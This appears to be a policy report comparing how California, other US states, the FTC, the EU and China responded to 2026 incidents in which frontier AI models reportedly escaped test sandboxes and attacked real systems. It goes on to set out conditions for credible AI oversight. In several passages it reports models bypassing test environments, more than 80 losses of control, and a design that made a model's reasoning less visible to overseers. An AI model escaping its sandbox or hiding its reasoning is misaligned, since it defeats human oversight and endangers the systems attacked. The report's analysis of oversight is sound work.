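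The companies had a reason to answer the Commission's questions even if they thought the Act did not cover the tests. Refusing a request "is finable on its own", the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. But without a ruling that the Act covered the tests, the Commission might obtain a full account of what went wrong and still be unable to punish the companies for it.

The EU would need more resolve against pressure from Trump to open formal investigations into two of the most important American AI companies than it needed to send questions. It would need much more to impose a large fine or order the companies to change how they test.

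### China's warnings and the silence about Kimi K3

Chinese officials responded to the summer's events mainly with warnings. The Standard reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about the general problem of frontier models bypassing test environments and attacking real systems. Later that month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

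Some new Chinese rules closely fit the incidents, but the incidents did not necessarily cause them. The policy on AI agents dates from May, before either American company had disclosed anything. Framework 3.0, which mentions such escapes, appeared in September, but officials had published the two earlier versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so a new one was probably due anyway. The incidents are more likely to have prompted the October proposal to ban exports of AI that is highly successful at escaping sandboxes.

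In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it, and no Chinese regulator is publicly known to have opened an investigation or asked the company for an explanation. The CAC may have dealt with Moonshot privately, but Chinese users of Kimi K3 could not find out whether it had. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, could read the company's technical report and a prosecutor's reply to it.

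Chinese state media did cover the American cases. On 5 December, Yicai's bulletin *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reported the planned EU investigations, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, and mentioned public concern about AI "loss of control". The only companies it named were OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Comparing the responses

The table measures speed from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and gives the position on 6 December.

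| Authority | Legal basis | Speed | Information obtained | Sanction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unfair-competition and public-nuisance law | Investigation in August; subpoena after 10 weeks; lawsuit after 17 | A count of more than 80 losses of control; little else of substance, according to the state | None; case pending |
| Other US states | Consumer-protection and privacy law | Letter after 13 days; Alabama's subpoena after 5 weeks | Not public | None |
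| FTC | Ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Inquiry already under way; legal demands after about 12 weeks | Not public | None |
| European Union | AI Act | Requests about the incidents within about 12 weeks; replies after 18 | Company documents and answers, all confidential | None; formal investigations reportedly planned |
| China | No known case | Official warning after 6 weeks | None known | None known |

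California went to court before the EU had opened a formal investigation, even though the EU had a law written for advanced AI and California was relying on general business law. Differences in procedure probably explain this as much as differences in determination. A prosecutor can file allegations and use the lawsuit to get more documents, while the Commission has to build much of its case before it can issue a decision. The EU could still impose a penalty first if the California case takes years.

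The comparison is least fair to China. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that tested their models outside China, so the CAC had no obvious way to investigate them. Kimi K3 is the nearest Chinese equivalent, but it reportedly left a British test environment rather than breaking into another company. A Chinese model attacking a Chinese business would be a much better test of whether Beijing acts against its own leading developers. The EU has not faced that test either, since neither of the companies it is questioning is European.

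California has faced it because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The state's case has already made more information public, including the figure of more than 80 losses of control. But that figure came from OpenAI, and Bonta says the company is still withholding the details. The lawsuit may force it to hand them over.

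## What makes national oversight credible

Oversight is credible when a company expects the government to detect and penalise a breach, even if doing so harms the government's own interests. California could lose tax revenue if it penalised OpenAI, and the EU could face American retaliation if it did the same. A company that knows this may expect officials to back down, however strict the law looks.

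### Why governments break their promises

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), the best-known study of this problem, is about English kings and their debts. In 1604–5 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609. The Stuart kings secured most of their loans by threat, and repayment was unpredictable.

A king can have reason to repay his debts to protect his reputation. Suppose he can keep £100 by defaulting but would lose access to future loans worth £10 a year to him. If he values each year's benefit at 95% of the previous year's, those loans are worth £190 to him now, so he repays. If a war then gives him a 20% chance of losing his throne each year, the loans are worth only about £32, and he defaults. North and Weingast point to a long history of defaults during major wars.

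After England's revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of his agreements. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, and judges became independent of the Crown. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. Historians still argue about how much the new institutions mattered. Robert Allen notes that interest rates did not fall immediately after 1688. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that giving more bodies a veto can improve credibility, depending on how a society's partisan interests are aligned.

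The kings' lenders needed a promise that the government would leave their money alone, while AI oversight depends on the government's promise to act against a company. The temptation to break either promise is similar. A government that thinks it is losing a race with China may care little about its reputation for strict enforcement ten years from now. Its promise is more believable if others, such as a judge who can demand reasons or a state prosecutor who can bring the case instead, can make it harder to back down.

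Majone (1998) points out in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that elections add to the problem because no majority can bind the next one. His main remedy is to delegate enforcement to an independent agency. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so because investors did not trust city governments to leave a utility alone once it had built its network.

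In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different procedures worked satisfactorily as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Courts therefore need to restrain the regulator as well as the company. A developer has more reason to pay for expensive safeguards if it trusts officials to judge them by the published rules.

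### When an industry captures its regulator

A government can also fail to enforce a rule because the industry has won over the officials responsible for the rule. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by supporting expensive rules that keep newcomers out. In *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, Carrigan and Coglianese note that his article became closely identified with "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in it.

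Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a high standard for proving regulatory capture. A critic must give a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately helped cause the change. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is.

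The high standard is useful because accusations of capture are easy to make. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53, but that law exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, so it would do little to keep them out of the market. The private White House briefing for a few large developers in August 2026 looks more like capture, but nobody has shown that those companies deliberately turned the rules against the public.

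Companies also use their influence to weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, federal banking regulators ruled that some state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. A federal AI law that overrode state AI laws without replacing the duties they impose would raise similar suspicions of capture.

Capture is usually a matter of degree. Suppose a rule has benefits worth 100 and costs of 40. If lobbying reduces the benefits by 30, the public still gains 30. If lobbying reduces them by 70, the public is better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suspect that the milder form is much more common, which is a reason to repair most captured rules instead of abolishing them.

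### Six conditions

Before a government can penalise a breach, a rule has to cover the conduct, officials have to obtain the evidence and understand it, any auditor has to report honestly, and politicians have to let the case proceed. If each of these five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the government will penalise only a third of breaches. The penalty must then exceed what the company gained. Credible oversight therefore needs:

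- standards that the company does not write alone;
- access to models and records;
- technical staff who can judge the evidence;
- auditors whom the company does not choose and pay;
- penalties that outweigh the gain from a breach;
- protection from political interference, with courts that also restrain the regulator.

### Standards, and which companies they cover

A company that writes its own standard can avoid breaking it by promising very little. The loose rules of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness. AI developers should still help write the standards, because they know things that officials don't. But a public body should decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears much of it.

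Standards written too early may prove wrong. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to KSL. A World Bank summary, *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, describes a general tension between committing to stable rules and responding to new circumstances. Levy and Spiller add that some countries may need inflexible rules to make their commitments credible.

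Legislators could reduce this tension by fixing the duty in law and letting a specialist body revise the tests, provided that it publishes its reasons. Developers would then know that their duty to prevent a catastrophic cyberattack was permanent, even if the tests changed every few months. The specialist body would still have to rely heavily on its own judgment, because nobody can yet measure such dangers well.

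Strict standards can also favour large companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, which benefits health but imposes costs that established firms can bear more easily than small innovators can. The banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis likewise led many smaller banks to leave the market.

Regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating individual models, would help with this problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A company might come under the rules once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain level. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and they point out that regulators already oversee banks and insurers as whole companies because financial products change quickly.

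Critics of model-based rules mainly object that the computing power used in training is becoming a poor guide to danger, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Company-wide rules could also cover risks not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system.

This design would have made two recent disputes easier to resolve. Google's duties would not have depended on whether Deep Think was a new model, and OpenAI could not have argued that its duties did not cover a research prototype it never meant to sell. But a small company could build something dangerous while spending less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that model-based rules have some role, and a regulator could keep one as a backstop for such cases.

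### Access to models and records

Regulators can act only on what they know. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report dangerous capabilities, test results and near misses to governments, and share some of this information with one another and with independent experts. The paper compares this with aviation, where regulators can inspect new aircraft technology in detail. The incidents of 2026 support the recommendation, because while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found an incident it had missed.

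Companies object that outsiders could leak their secrets or let someone steal a dangerous model. Kolt and colleagues take this concern seriously and say that any agency receiving such information must be able to protect it. The agency would also need technical competence, the authority to respond and enough independence to act impartially. A government without secure facilities could inspect the model on the developer's premises.

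Dario Amodei proposed a similar arrangement in September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic then gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An evaluator inside the company can ask why engineers dropped a test or ignored an alert, even though a published report might never mention either event.

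OpenAI ran a smaller pilot with METR and Redwood Research. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that the two groups had access to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the Hugging Face incident. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

Both companies chose their evaluators and could end the arrangement. Evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may also start to see problems as the staff do, a danger James Kwak calls cultural capture in Carpenter and Moss's edited volume. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces the same risk with the inspectors it stations at American power plants, so it limits how long each one can stay at a site. An AI regulator could use embedded inspectors in the same way, with a legal right of access the company could not withdraw.

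### When employees report a problem

Employees often know about a problem before any inspector does, but they may have a lot to lose by speaking. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms, and Sam Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

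In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote an open letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protected people who reported illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated.

A new dispute began on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company was looking for the source of a September article about Astra, which reportedly used a design that made its reasoning less visible to people. Security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear.

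OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers deny being the source of the leak. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the researchers' letter in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety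 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was her access to a manager's email. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*, she says she had this access for recruitment work and had asked the company to remove it. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the manager immediately.

OpenAI has not published its findings or named the rules it says the researchers broke, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks a valuable design. But even if these dismissals were fair, employees who don't know which conversations are allowed may avoid auditors. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over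 Signal chats*.

Clear instructions would help, and Anthropic has told its staff what they may share with METR. It excludes "model architectures", the internal designs of its models, because it thinks they are especially likely to leak. The three OpenAI researchers say they had been warning about new architectures that could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who cannot discuss architecture might miss such a problem.

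California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with authority to deal with it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the act does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, so an employee who spoke only to an evaluator such as METR might have no protection under it.

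EU law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report to their employer or the authorities, and sometimes people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent. But most researchers at the leading developers work in the United States, where they may struggle to use these protections.

China's cybersecurity law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. A 2019 policy from the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for rewarding and protecting insiders who report serious violations. These rules help people who report to the state, but an employee who went public after officials ignored a warning would have no comparable protection.

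### Technical staff

Officials who don't understand a test have to accept the company's explanation of it, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing's flight-control software. Moss and Carpenter describe how Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three American public health agencies with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of the industries they regulated and had built up their own scientific expertise. That expertise is a plausible explanation for their greater independence, but four agencies are too few to establish it.

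AI companies can pay far more than governments, and the field is small. Contributors to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, have since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, OpenAI and, in Cuéllar's case, Anthropic. Such moves spread expertise and are not evidence that anyone acted improperly. Still, an official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason not to antagonise it. Nolan McCarty, another contributor to the volume on capture, recommends that agencies offer specialists careers that depend less on the regulated industry.

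Majone (2000) argues in *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation* that the EU has often given its institutions more work than they had money to do. His main exception is medicines. Under a 1975 procedure, a company with approval in one country could ask five others to recognise that approval, but national regulators objected to one another's decisions almost routinely. A central agency created under a 1993 law then introduced strict deadlines. Its expert committees also became more independent of national governments, because their members wanted an international reputation for good science.

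This is a good precedent for pooling scarce AI experts in one well-funded body. The game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue for dividing oversight instead, because a company finds it harder to collude with several regulators than with one. But McCarty's work suggests that an agency without enough expertise will depend on the industry for information even if its officials are honest. AI regulators have so few experts that pooling them seems better, with courts and journalists providing some of the outside scrutiny.

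### Auditors the company does not choose

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. The best evidence for not letting clients choose their auditors comes from the Gujarat experiment, where taking away that choice was part of a package of changes that sharply reduced false pollution readings. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that evaluators hired by AI companies would also be vulnerable to undue pressure. The White House Accord promises outside audits, but the White House did not answer directly when the news agency asked how the administration would monitor the accord.

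Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so randomly assigning auditors could give a developer one that does not understand its systems. Officials could instead choose from a short list of qualified firms and pay them from a levy on developers, but officials might themselves favour lenient firms.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed. California's voluntary scheme for state-approved verification organisations borrows some of this approach.

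A regulatory market could attract expertise that governments can't afford to hire. But companies would choose their own regulator, so regulators might compete for clients by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to detect this leniency from the results. That could work for common harms such as fraud, where a lenient regulator's clients would soon have a worse record. It would work badly for rare catastrophes, because even a careless regulator could go years without one.

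The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, focuses on how much confidence an audit deserves. It proposes four levels of assurance. An auditor at the lowest level has limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Auditors at the highest level check continuously, using methods intended to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

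These grades would make it harder for a company to present a quick review of its paperwork as proof of safety. Legislators could also require more assurance from the most capable developers and less from small ones, which would limit the cost. But a company could still earn a high grade for meeting a weak standard.

### Penalties that outweigh the gain

SB 53's maximum fine is trivial compared with what a large developer could gain from an early release. A fine set as a share of turnover deters large companies better and is easier on small ones. The likelihood of being fined also matters, as it did for the factories in Gujarat.

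Very large penalties can be less believable than smaller ones because they also hurt people outside the company. If the EU withdrew a leading model, hospitals and businesses that relied on it would lose access, so a developer might reasonably doubt that officials would do it. A regulator that can only send a letter or ban a product may therefore rely on letters.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that regulators should start with persuasion and gradually move to harsher penalties if a company does not cooperate. The EU's powers come closest to this, since they range from requesting information to imposing fines and ordering a model's withdrawal from the market. However, a developer could release several models while officials work through these steps, so regulators also need emergency powers for urgent dangers.

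### Political interference and the courts

Politicians can undo all the other protections by telling a regulator to drop a case. Research by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that political appointees measurably changed how the US mine safety agency acted. The agency was also more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. AI regulators may similarly become less aggressive once the public stops thinking about the Hugging Face attack.

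Majone warns that national regulators will be tempted to go easy on domestic companies, and he sees supranational supervision as a way to make strict rules more credible. His argument partly favours the EU, where the Commission supervises AI developers for all 27 countries and most of the leading developers are foreign. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also conducts trade policy and has to deal with threats from Washington. In 2000, Majone was already worried that the Commission was becoming more political, and he preferred to give such powers to independent European agencies.

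Voters cannot remove the head of an independent agency, so Majone argues that such agencies need strong accountability. The economist Bennett McCallum made a more basic objection, that delegation may only move the problem, because a government that can't keep its promise to enforce a rule may not keep its promise to leave an agency alone either. Trump's dismissal of the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission shows that this can happen. Independence still makes interference politically harder, because dismissing a commissioner is public and invites a lawsuit, whereas an official can drop an investigation quietly.

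Courts can restrain a regulator that acts for political reasons or ignores its own rules, but they move more slowly than AI develops and usually act only after someone with a legal right to sue does so. A company that a regulator has treated harshly can easily sue, while members of the public may not be able to challenge a regulator that was too lenient, especially if its decision was secret. Legislators could help by requiring regulators to publish their reasons for closing a case and by giving a wider range of people the right to challenge these decisions.

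### How the three systems rate

The ratings below cover only powers and rules in force in early December 2026. The United States has one rating covering both state and federal bodies. "Partial" includes oversight systems that do well on content but poorly on dangerous capabilities. The EU's rating for access would fall if a court ruled that the AI Act did not cover tests before release. Its rating for penalties is based on powers that the Commission has not yet used against an AI developer.

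| Condition | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards the company does not write alone | **Weak.** State laws enforce frameworks that developers write, and federal officials keep their criteria private. | **Partial.** The law requires developers to reduce risk whatever their frameworks promise, but they still write the frameworks. | **Partial.** The state sets pass marks for content, but most rules on dangerous capabilities are only guidance. |
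| Access to models and records | **Partial.** States receive summaries and can issue subpoenas, but testing by federal officials is formally voluntary. | **Strong.** The Commission can demand documents and test models with the same access as the developer's employees. | **Partial.** Companies must submit assessments before launching public chatbots, but the rules exempt models used only for research. |
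| Technical staff | **Partial.** The National Security Agency has cyber expertise, but the government sidelined its civilian AI testers. | **Partial.** The AI Office has safety specialists, but too few to test many frontier models. | **Partial.** Specialist teams check content, but their ability to test for dangerous capabilities is unclear. |
| Auditors the company does not choose and pay | **Weak.** Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers will choose the auditors. | **Partial.** The Commission can appoint its own experts, but the law does not require regular independent audits. | **Partial.** Officials check content themselves, but no independent body is known to audit for dangerous capabilities. |
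| Penalties that outweigh the gain | **Weak.** SB 53's maximum fine is tiny for a large developer, and courts have not decided whether older laws can do more. | **Strong.** The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of turnover or withdraw its model. | **Partial.** Officials can suspend a service, but most guidance on dangerous capabilities carries no penalty. |
| Protection from political interference, with courts that restrain the regulator | **Partial.** Courts and state prosecutors are independent of the president, but federal AI officials are not. | **Partial.** Judges can overturn the Commission's decisions, but the AI Office belongs to a political body under foreign pressure. | **Weak.** The Communist Party directs the regulator, and courts follow its leadership's priorities. |
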